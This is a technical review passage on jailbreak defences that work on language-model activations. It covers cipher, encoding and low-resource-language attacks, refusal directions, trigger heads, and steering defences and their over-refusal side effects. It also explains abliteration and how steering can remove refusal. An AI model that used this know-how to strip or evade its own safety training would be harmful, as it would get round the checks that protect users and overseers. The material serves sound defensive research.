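*HARC* (2026), a paper on harmfulness and refusal directions, offers some evidence that signs of harm can appear as late as the reply, although this evidence comes from requests wrapped in program code, not ciphers. While the model read these prompts, its activations were low along both directions and close to those for harmless prompts. They moved away from the harmless ones only during the reply, and even then did not reach the region of ordinary harmful text. Prompts from DAN, a persona jailbreak, still produced a harmfulness signal while the model was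 reading, so a gate on the prompt would have had a signal to detect.

### Can models of this size use ciphers?

Most of the defences in this literature run on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are poor at ciphers. Gross, Kaya and colleagues, in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested three such models and GPT-5 on ten ciphers and encodings. In one task, the models had to convert 15 common words, such as "water" and "chair", into each cipher. In the other, they had to work out each word from a short definition and then write it in the cipher. Each of the 30 prompts per cipher included two or three worked examples, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Only an exact match counted as correct.

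| Cipher or encoding | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak (digits for similar letters) | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Caesar (shift of 3) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| ROT13 (shift of 13) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Rail Fence (reordered letters) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
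| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère (changing shift) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Total out of 300 | 20 | 53 | 66 | 299 |

Exact matching makes the small models look somewhat worse than they are, because Llama and Gemma often missed by only one or two characters. The tasks also test whether a model can write a cipher, while an attacker mainly needs it to read one. Even so, GPT-5 did so much better that results on small models may be a poor guide to large ones. A large model can probably read an encoded request and answer it, which makes a missed refusal more serious. But it may also decode the request early enough for a gate to detect the harm.

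To see when decoding happens, Gross and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. When a model translated a cipher into English, the whole English word appeared at once rather than letter by letter. When Llama translated English into a cipher, the English word usually appeared by layers 22 to 24, began to split at layer 28 and became the cipher's characters in the last two layers. Gemma was an exception with Base64, producing the first characters without the English word ever appearing. They applied the logit lens only to prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the Llama results cover little beyond Leetspeak and Pig Latin.

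To compare ciphers with languages, they then averaged the embeddings of 45 prompts for each of 16 languages and ten ciphers on two Llama models. The ciphers clustered together, while German, French, Spanish and Japanese formed separate groups. Amharic and two Arctic languages, Inupiaq and Kalaallisut, lay closer to the ciphers, especially ROT13.

Steering gave similar results. Gross and colleagues built a vector from ROT13 texts paired with their English translations and added it to Llama 3.1 8B at layers 7 to 14. The model then answered ordinary questions in languages such as Swahili, Welsh, Somali and Greek. Vectors for shifts of 7 and 21 also produced a mixture of languages, and on some tasks produced ROT13 instead of the intended cipher. Steering had little effect on Qwen and Gemma at moderate strengths and made them produce mostly random text at high ones.

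Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents ciphers and less common languages in related ways. A simpler explanation is that the vector mostly represents "not English". Llama could not write ROT13 in any of the 30 prompts, so a push away from English may have led it to whatever else it could write. Amharic may be close to the ciphers because Llama processes both poorly.

None of the prompts were harmful, and the experiments did not measure refusal. The results give a reason to expect that defences which fail in Amharic might also fail on ciphers, but they don't show that the model has a refusal direction that works for both.

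### A signal that arrives too late

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, addresses refusal more directly. In each of three models, Frank identified an attention head, a small unit within a layer's attention mechanism, that seems to start the process leading to refusal. Later heads then strengthen the push toward refusal. Frank calls the first head a gate, but this report uses "trigger head" to avoid confusion with the gates in conditional steering. The trigger head is at layer 17 in Qwen3-8B and layer 13 in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

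For the cipher test, Frank rewrote 120 prompts per model in a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, and included examples from which the model could infer the mapping. The prompts for Phi and Gemma were harmful requests, and those for Qwen concerned politically sensitive topics in China. Frank then measured how far the activations lay along a direction estimated by contrasting sensitive and matched harmless prompts in plain text.

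| Model | Layer | Score in plain text | Score in cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

A gate with a threshold set on plain text would probably let these sensitive prompts in cipher through. On Qwen, they scored far below harmless plain prompts, which averaged 110.5. This also suggests that the direction does not measure the same thing in cipher as in plain text. If the cipher had merely hidden the sensitive content, the scores should have dropped only to about the harmless average.

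The trigger head also lost most of its influence. Frank swapped its activation between sensitive and harmless prompts and measured how much this changed the signal along the direction. With enciphered prompts, replacing the head's activation on a sensitive prompt changed the signal about 99% less in Phi and Gemma, and 70% less in Qwen. The models mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle.

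In Phi, enciphered prompts looked harmless at the trigger head's layer, but their scores rose above those of harmless prompts at layers 24 to 29. Some relevant information may arrive after the head that would have acted on it. When Frank copied in the head's activation from the plain version of the same prompt, Phi refused 58 of 120 enciphered prompts, up from none. This supports the idea that the later parts of the refusal process still work when triggered, but an automatic rule counted the refusals and nobody checked them by hand. The same test produced no refusals in Qwen, although Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 prompts even in plain text.

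The late signal could mean that the model has understood the request, but Frank does not claim this. It could also come from processing a cipher, which would raise the scores of harmless enciphered prompts too. Testing those prompts would help separate the two explanations. If the signal does reflect harm, a defender could read a later layer or combine several. Frank suggests testing deeper detectors but did not build one.

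### How steering defences did against encoded attacks

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, which adjust the steering to each request, were both tested against Cipher, an attack based on Yuan and colleagues' work, and Jailbroken, which uses encodings such as Base64. AdaSteer was also tested against Multilingual, which translates requests into low-resource languages. Each attack used 100 harmful questions from AdvBench. The next table shows the share of prompts that each model refused in the tests by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, with CAST for comparison.

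| Attack and model | No defence | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Cipher, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Cipher, Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Jailbroken, Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 76% | 85% |
| Jailbroken, Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Jailbroken, Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 65% | 86% |
| Multilingual, Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 46% | 100% |
| Multilingual, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 9% | 90% |
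| Multilingual, Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 4% | 86% |

Sheng and colleagues ran the Cipher and Jailbroken attacks on the same models.

| Attack and model | No defence | Fixed addition | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 100% | 67% | 63% |
| Cipher, Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Cipher, Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Jailbroken, Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 100% | 81% | 92% |
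| Jailbroken, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| Jailbroken, Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 96% | 66% | 99% |

These are large improvements, and the encoded attacks were new to AdaSteer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues estimated its directions from plain prompts, using only 5 to 15 harmful requests that each model had answered and equally small comparison sets. They used four persona-style jailbreak prompts to adjust the defence. AlphaSteer was not trained on these attacks either, but its broad collection of training jailbreaks may have included other kinds of disguised text.

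JBShield's low attack success rate includes Base64 and Zulu attacks, but the defence was calibrated on examples of both. This shows that a defender can handle an encoding known in advance, which is much easier than handling a new one.

Cipher was still the hardest of the seven attacks for AdaSteer on Llama and Gemma, and it caused most of AlphaSteer's failures on Llama. AdaSteer's measurements on Llama suggest that this is because Cipher prompts were the closest to harmless requests, which averaged between 6 and 18 on its axis from harmful to harmless. Cipher prompts averaged −12.8, Multilingual −14.7 and Jailbroken −15.4, and all three attacks hide the wording of a request. The other four attacks averaged between −17.0 and −25.6. AdaSteer therefore pushed Cipher prompts towards compliance more than those of any other attack. Removing the compliance vector raised the refusal rate for Cipher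 prompts from 82% to 96% on Llama and from 75% to 100% on Gemma, but lowered it from 88% to 76% on Qwen.

### What counts as stopping a cipher?

The judge in the AdaSteer tests checked only whether a reply explicitly rejected the question. Llama refused 0% of the prompts without the defence, but its scores in the ten-cipher study suggest that it may have misread many of them or replied with nonsense. If so, the attack was much less dangerous than it looks, and part of the defence's improvement came from refusing requests that the model could not have fulfilled.

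CAST made the same models refuse no Cipher prompts in one paper and between 33% and 80% in the other, though both papers call the attack Cipher. The higher rates come from Sheng and colleagues' version of CAST, whose gate apparently also opened for harmless maths problems. It may therefore have opened for ciphers because they were unfamiliar rather than because it detected harm.

Neither paper reports testing harmless requests in the same cipher, which would settle this. Their harmless prompts are ordinary English questions and, for AlphaSteer, maths problems. AlphaSteer would be especially useful to test because it could push a recipe in Base64 strongly towards refusal if the recipe doesn't resemble its harmless training data.

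This worry is realistic, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that even unsteered Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly every request written in look-alike characters, harmful or not. In Aziz and colleagues' tests on low-resource languages, AdaSteer on average raised refusal of harmless requests more than refusal of harmful ones, so its scores of 86 to 100% on the Multilingual attack may include many indiscriminate refusals.

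The Multilingual attack probably also involves more than translation. Undefended Gemma refused only 1% of the attack's prompts, but Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma refused 70% of plain harmful requests in low-resource languages. The attack's prompts may include a jailbreak instruction, or the refusal rates may differ because the languages or judges were different.

Detectors have the same problem. RTV, which Derya and Sunar propose as a replacement for JBShield, caught every Base64 and Zulu prompt in their test. But a harmless Base64 request should also look unlike the plain prompts that RTV treats as normal, so RTV may flag it too. RTV's false-alarm rate comes from a general set of harmless prompts. Blocking all Zulu would be much harder to defend than blocking all Base64, which may be acceptable in a customer-service chatbot but not in a coding assistant, where people have ordinary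 reasons to paste encoded text.

### Is there a refusal direction for enciphered prompts?

None of these studies estimates a refusal direction from enciphered prompts, and perhaps no published study does. Frank applies directions estimated from plain text, as does AdaSteer. Gross and colleagues build a vector from ciphertext, but it represents the cipher rather than refusal.

Estimating a cipher direction from a small model would be difficult. Too few refusals probably weakened Ivanova's Bashkir direction, and the Cipher attack produces even fewer, with undefended models refusing at most 1 of 100 prompts. That leaves too few refused prompts to average over. Subtracting the activations for harmless enciphered prompts from those for harmful ones would at best capture harmfulness rather than refusal, and only if the model had decoded the text. A larger model that reads ciphers well and sometimes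 refuses them would be a better subject. Researchers could then check whether its cipher direction matches the English one, and whether ablating the English direction removes refusals in cipher, as it did in Bashkir.

### Decoding the text before checking it

A defender can also avoid the problem by decoding the request outside the model. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu. The system tries a standard Base64 decoder, sends Zulu text to Google Translate, and tests Caesar shifts until a language detector recognises English. It then passes the result to Llama Guard 3, the separate safety classifier, which Yang, Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned on jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of harmful prompts detected.

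| Input form | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

These figures combine the effects of decoding and fine-tuning, but other results in the paper allow a rough estimate of the effect of decoding alone. The test covered ten types of attack with equal numbers of prompts. Adding only the decoder raised overall detection from 57.7% to 76.2%, a gain of 18.6 points. If the whole gain came from the three encoded types, it averaged 18.6 × 10 / 3 = 62 points on each, which would raise their average detection rate from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard detected 82% of the same harmful prompts when they were undisguised, so decoding would have recovered most of the detection lost to encoding.

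Fine-tuning without the decoder worked even better overall, with a detection rate of 92.3%. The tuned classifier must have caught at least (923 − 700) / 3 = 74% of the encoded prompts on average, even if it caught every prompt from the other seven attacks. It may have learned to decode them, or it may have learned to treat all encoded text as harmful. Its training examples came from the same ten attacks, and Yang and colleagues describe training it to label jailbreak prompts as unsafe.

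Yang and colleagues combine detection and false alarms in one measure:

overall performance = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

DecipherGuard scored 96.4% with a detection rate of 94.1%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. The same calculation gives about 0.1% both for Llama Guard alone and for Llama Guard with only the decoder added. But the 2,000 harmless prompts came from Alpaca in plain form, so these rates don't show how often harmless requests in Base64 or Zulu would trigger false alarms. Decoding should help there, because the classifier, fine-tuned or not, would receive an ordinary English question if the decoder recognised the format.

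The decoder adds little delay, about 38 milliseconds to a check that takes 333, and nearly all of the added time goes to the Caesar cipher. Its main weakness is that it handles only three input forms, whereas Frank's cipher used a mapping that the model had to learn from examples in the prompt. A model that can learn a new cipher from a few examples can always read some texts that a fixed list of decoders cannot. For known encodings, however, a defender could also pass the decoded request to the model, so that an activation gate could work on plain English. Yang and colleagues tested only the external classifier, not this combination.

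## Can these defences be separated from ordinary ability?

Adding a fixed refusal vector can stop nearly every jailbreak, but it also impairs ordinary use. AlphaSteer's null-space constraint avoids most of this damage, but only for harmless prompts that resemble its training data. Whether a defence can avoid the damage more generally depends on how separate the model's representations of harm and refusal are from everything else it represents. Researchers call this separability, and they use the word in three senses.

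Two directions are geometrically separate if their cosine similarity is close to zero. They are causally separate if changing an activation along one has no effect on how the model uses the other, at that layer or any later one. A defence is behaviourally separate from ordinary ability if the model does harmless tasks equally well with and without it. Users care only about behaviour, but researchers often use cosine similarity as a proxy for causal and behavioural separation because it is the easiest to compute.

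### Making one direction orthogonal to another

Suppose a defender tries to stop enciphered requests by ablating a direction that distinguishes enciphered text from plain text. Let the harm direction be (1, 0) and the cipher direction (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine similarity is 0.6. A harmful request in plain text has activation (2, 0). Its component along the cipher direction is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so ablation subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The harm component has dropped from 2 to 1.28, so a gate with a threshold of 1.5 would miss the request even though it contained no cipher.

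The usual remedy is orthogonalisation, which removes from the cipher direction the part it shares with the harm direction:

(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Scaled to length one, this is (0, 1), and ablating it leaves the request at (2, 0). However, ablation no longer removes the whole cipher signal. An enciphered harmful request at (2, 3) has a component of 3.6 along the original cipher direction, and ablating (0, 1) moves it to (2, 0), where that component is still 1.2.

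### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Orthogonalisation protects the harm component only at the layer where the defender intervenes. Later layers combine components in non-linear ways. Suppose that one of them computes a refusal signal as

max(0, harm + decoding − 4)

where "decoding" measures how fully the model has recovered the text, along a direction perpendicular to harm. With a harm component of 3 and a decoding component of 2, the signal is 1 and the model refuses. Ablating the decoding direction leaves the harm component at 3, but the signal falls to zero and the refusal disappears.

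Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore use a stricter criterion for independence than a right angle. They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one does not change how closely the activations align with the other across the layers. Using gradient-based optimisation, they found several directions that each control refusal and roughly meet this criterion. They also found concept cones for refusal. Each cone contains every combination a r₁ + b r₂ + … with non-negative weights, and all of these combinations affect refusal.

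Having more than one direction that produces refusal makes it harder to show that a change does not affect refusal. If r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1, 0) both produce refusal, then the steering vector (0, −2, 4) is perpendicular to r₁ but still acts against refusal because its component along r₂ is −2.

A small cosine is also less reassuring than it seems in a large model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 0.016, so almost any pair would have a cosine near zero. The vector's length also matters, because a vector of length 50 with a cosine of only 0.1 to the refusal direction still moves activations by 5 along that direction. Noisy estimates can also look perpendicular when the underlying directions are not, as may have happened with Ivanova's Bashkir direction.

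### One refusal direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues could stop most refusals by removing a single direction, but removing several can work better. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, summarised the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts with a self-organising map, a grid of 16 points that spreads out to follow the shape of the data. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives 16 candidate directions. With a grid of one point, the method is the same as difference in means. The table gives attack success rates on 159 harmful prompts after removing one direction or the best set of two to seven.

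| Model | One direction removed | Several removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 96% |

Piras and colleagues describe the directions as closely related, so they may belong to one region of activation space rather than being separate mechanisms. The comparison also somewhat favours the larger set of directions, because the researchers used a search to choose the most effective combination for each model.

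The advantage of removing several directions rather than one did not appear in a larger comparison by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. Across eight undefended models, the harm score (from 0 to 1) averaged 0.42 after removing several directions found by self-organising maps and 0.46 after removing one. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so it remains unclear how much the extra directions add.

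*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* also reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal and non-compliance. But according to Brugere and colleagues' summary, steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused.

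These findings are consistent with each other if a model has several routes to refusal. Steering with a single direction would then work because pushing along any one route can cause a refusal. But a defender who checks that a change doesn't affect one route has not checked the others.

### Removing mistaken refusals

Some of the better evidence for separation comes from work on over-refusal. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) estimated a false-refusal direction from harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They made it orthogonal to the refusal direction for truly harmful prompts and ablated what remained. The models refused fewer harmless prompts and largely kept their safety and general ability.

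This evidence is about behaviour, so it counts for more than a cosine similarity. But removing mistaken refusals is a different task from adding missing ones, and the same idea still caused many refusals of harmless requests when Sheng and colleagues tested it as a jailbreak defence.

### Cleaning up ordinary steering vectors

People also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing the format of replies, and this can accidentally weaken refusal. If a defender can remove the part of the steering vector that weakens refusal and keep the intended effect, then refusal and the intended behaviour are separable to that extent.

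*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on deliberately corrupted vectors. The vectors, made from altered example texts, were meant to make a model answer in Spanish, French, lower case or bold type, but they also steered it away from refusing. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rates were 20 to 55%, which was 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with clean vectors.

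The repair was to make each corrupted vector orthogonal to the refusal direction. On average, it recovered 82% of the safety gap, defined as

(rate with corrupted vector − rate after repair) / (rate with corrupted vector − rate with clean vector)

For example, if a corrupted vector had raised the rate from 5% to 55%, recovering 82% of the gap would lower it to 14%. Compliance with the intended format on harmless prompts changed by at most nine points, and by almost nothing on average.

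This is good evidence that a writing style can be separated from refusal, but the case is favourable because removing the refusal direction should undo most of the corruption. The corruption tilted each vector along that direction, giving it a cosine of 0.22 to 0.59 with the direction that suppresses refusal.

Ordinary steering vectors are harder to repair. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. The effect did not always match the meaning of the trait. For instance, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

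A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted these effects well. For one type of jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors on every model except the smallest. Even a small overlap can have a large effect. The fitted slope for Qwen2.5-32B was −193, so a cosine 0.1 lower was associated with an extra rise of about 19 points in the attack success rate per unit of steering strength.

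Yet removing the refusal direction from the vectors typically reduced their effect on the attack success rate by only 15 to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors may overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the component that the projection removed. The vectors' alignment with the refusal direction seems to predict their effect closely without being its main cause.

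### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for whichever direction restored safety when they removed it from the steering vector, instead of removing a known refusal direction. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' gate of the same name.

The search minimises

L_safety + λ_e (L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f (L_false − ε_f)

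Here L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal on harmful prompts, L_effect measures how far the cleaned vector departs from the original's intended effect, and L_false measures how much it raises refusal of harmless prompts. The ε values are the permitted limits. The weights λ rise while a limit is exceeded and fall once it is met, which prevents the search from achieving safety by making the model refuse everything.

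The table gives the attack success rate averaged over three traits and seven attack settings. The percentages in brackets are the share of the safety gap recovered, calculated from those averages.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% (13%) | 15.7% (184%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% (45%) | 7.5% (108%) |
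| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% (15%) | 2.3% (93%) |

The cleaned vectors produced 88 to 113% of the original change in behaviour, depending on the model. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts was at most about three points higher than the unsteered model's. The vectors also protected against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, attacks that Li and Kasneci had not used in training.

On both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often than on the unsteered model, so the method did more than remove the harm that steering had caused. Removing a direction from a vector can introduce a push towards refusal, which may explain this. For example, if refusal is (1, 0) and the vector is (0, 5), removing the direction (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.4, 1.8), which points partly towards refusal. Reversing the vector's sign should then weaken refusal, but on Qwen2.5-7B most attacks succeeded less often with either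 sign. General disturbance to the model may explain some of the drop in successful attacks, since even random vectors stopped many jailbreaks in Ball and colleagues' tests.

On Qwen2.5-7B with a power-seeking vector, removing two refusal directions lowered the attack success rate slightly further than removing one, but more than halved the vector's intended effect. Removing four or eight gave no better protection than removing one. A defender therefore does not always have to remove several refusal directions, even though several exist.

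The limits on side effects were essential. Li and Kasneci steered Llama towards corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, with and without these limits. The next table shows the changes from the unsteered model. A judge scored corrigibility from 0 to 10.

| Search | Attack success rate | Behaviour score | Harmless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
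| No limit on harmless refusal | +0.2 points | +1.50 | +13.2 points |
| No limit on change in behaviour | −0.7 points | −1.34 | +9.8 points |
| Neither limit | −0.7 points | −4.15 | +50.4 points |

The last version made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts, but it looks as safe as any other if attack success is the only measure. A separable component existed in this case, but the search found it only because the objective included the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

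### Side effects beyond refusal

Most papers on steering defences measure ability with examinations and mathematics. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked more widely, at 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral judgement and social behaviour such as flattery. For each intervention, they calculated entanglement as the root mean square change on the datasets outside its target:

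entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. For example, changes of 0, 0, 10 and −10 points average to zero but give an entanglement of √(200/4) = 7.1.

Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2% throughout. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic. It also severely worsened moral judgement and explicit bias on Llama, but had negligible effects on both on Qwen.

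These results apply to jailbreak defences only indirectly, because Siu and colleagues tested removing the refusal direction but not adding it. They said they left out addition because it causes indiscriminate refusal and because the models already refused more than 95% of the harmful prompts. A defence that adds the direction might have different side effects.

The study still gives a reason to doubt the usual tests of ability, because MMLU and GSM8K would miss most side effects if steering mostly affects flattery and moral judgement. The small effect on reasoning also depends on keeping the steering moderate. In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any intervention that changed next-token probabilities on everyday prompts by more than a set amount, and dropping this check often more than doubled entanglement. Strong steering by a fixed amount can destroy mathematical ability,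 as it did for Qwen and Gemma in Sheng and colleagues' tests.

Applying the intervention through a gate like that of Lee and colleagues reduced the side effects of refusal steering without making it less effective. The gate worked less well for bias, because prompts about bias resembled the everyday prompts used for calibration, and the gate opened too often.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) found that even steering in random directions can make models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Overlap with the refusal direction does not easily explain this, because a random direction is almost always nearly orthogonal to it. Disturbing the model can be enough to weaken its safety training, and keeping a steering vector orthogonal to the refusal direction does not prevent that.

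### Separating harm from the language or cipher

None of these separation studies tests requests in ciphers or low-resource languages, but the same distinctions apply to them. A defender could suppress the model's ability to understand a cipher or language, for instance by ablating the direction that represents it. The defender could instead leave that ability intact and steer only when a request in that cipher or language is harmful.

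Suppose the harm direction is (1, 0) and the input-form direction is (0, 1), with a harmless request at (0.2, 3) and a harmful one at (2, 3). Ablating the form direction moves them to (0.2, 0) and (2, 0), which removes the model's information about form from both. A defence that adds refusal only when the harm component exceeds 1 changes only the harmful request.

Suppressing the model's ability to understand Yoruba would be harder to justify than suppressing its ability to understand Base64, as is also true of blocking them outright. Suppressing one language or encoding might also impair the model's understanding of others if, as Gross and colleagues suggest, Llama represents ciphers and less common languages in related ways.

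Suppressing comprehension could even make the model less safe, because interfering with decoding may remove the harm signal that would have led to refusal. But comprehension need not depend on that signal, so a defence that acts on it after the model has understood the text may leave comprehension intact.

The table sets out what each kind of defence should do to requests in a given form. These are predictions, not results.

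| Test in the same input form | Suppresses comprehension | Refuses everything in the form | Acts on harm within the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Uncertain, with more confused replies | Rises | Rises |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Uncertain, with more confused replies | Rises | Little change |
| Accuracy in translating or decoding harmless text | Falls | Falls because of refusals | Little change |
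| Quality of replies to harmless questions | Falls | Falls because of refusals | Little change |

Distinguishing the last two columns requires harmless requests as well as harmful ones, both in the same form. The two sets should also match in subject, length and wording, because otherwise the defence might pass by reacting to style. Some of the harmless requests should sound dangerous, as XSTest questions do.

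The test also needs enough prompts. If a model refuses none of 50 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The model must also be able to do the tasks to begin with, which was rarely true in Aziz and colleagues' test of general ability in low-resource languages.

Researchers could test whether form and harm are causally separate by ablating the form direction and checking whether the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in later layers. They could then change the harm component and check whether the model still translates the text correctly. Using a random vector of the same length as a control would show how much of either effect comes from disturbing the activations in general.

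### When separability helps an attacker

A drawback of a cleanly separable refusal direction is that anyone with the model's weights can remove refusal with little damage to its other abilities, a practice known as abliteration.

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, deliberately makes the direction less separable. For each layer, it measures how far apart harmful and harmless activations lie along their difference in means:

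d = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If the means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, d is 4. If training moves the means to 2.1 and 1.9 and leaves the variances unchanged, d falls to 0.04. Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering d just by shrinking its activations.

Training adds a small update to the weights. Each step selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate and reduces d for them. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals of harmful requests and its answers to harmless ones, and train the updated model to refuse even after its reply has begun by agreeing. Refusal then has to depend on something other than the direction that abliteration estimates.

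Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, against four attacks that edit the weights and one that supplies the opening of the reply. The average harm score fell from 0.50 to 0.08. The table shows results for three of the models. Its harm scores are averages over the five attacks, and its other columns describe the models before any attack.

| Model | Harm score, undefended → INSEP | Harmless refusal, undefended → INSEP | MMLU, undefended → INSEP |
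|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 → 0.09 | 6.0% → 8.7% | 46.7% → 48.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.46 → 0.06 | 4.3% → 11.1% | 39.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 → 0.08 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 78.2% → 78.3% |

The main drawback is over-refusal. It was highest on Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless prompts with INSEP, while no undefended model refused more than about 10%. Many of these prompts, which came from XSTest and OR-Bench, sound dangerous, so the rate on everyday requests may be lower.

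The protection is also specific to this kind of attack. On Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning brought the harm score to 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. Attackers who searched several token positions for a better direction raised the worst-case score on the same model to 0.33. A version trained on those positions reduced it to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model.

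INSEP also shows that the three senses of separability do not always hold together. On Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC for telling harmful from harmless prompts along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than chance. But a different direction, which gives less weight to dimensions where activations vary a lot anyway, still separated the prompts with an AUC of 0.999. Ablating that direction left the harm score at 0.04, so the direction did not control refusal.

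For activation defences, this suggests that a gate using the difference in means would fail on a model trained with INSEP, while a trained classifier might still work. Besides detecting harm, the defence would need a direction that makes the model refuse. Estimates of the refusal direction became shorter and less consistent after INSEP, which could make steering along it less reliable. Brugere and colleagues did not test steering on the defended models, so it is unclear whether a developer could combine it with INSEP.
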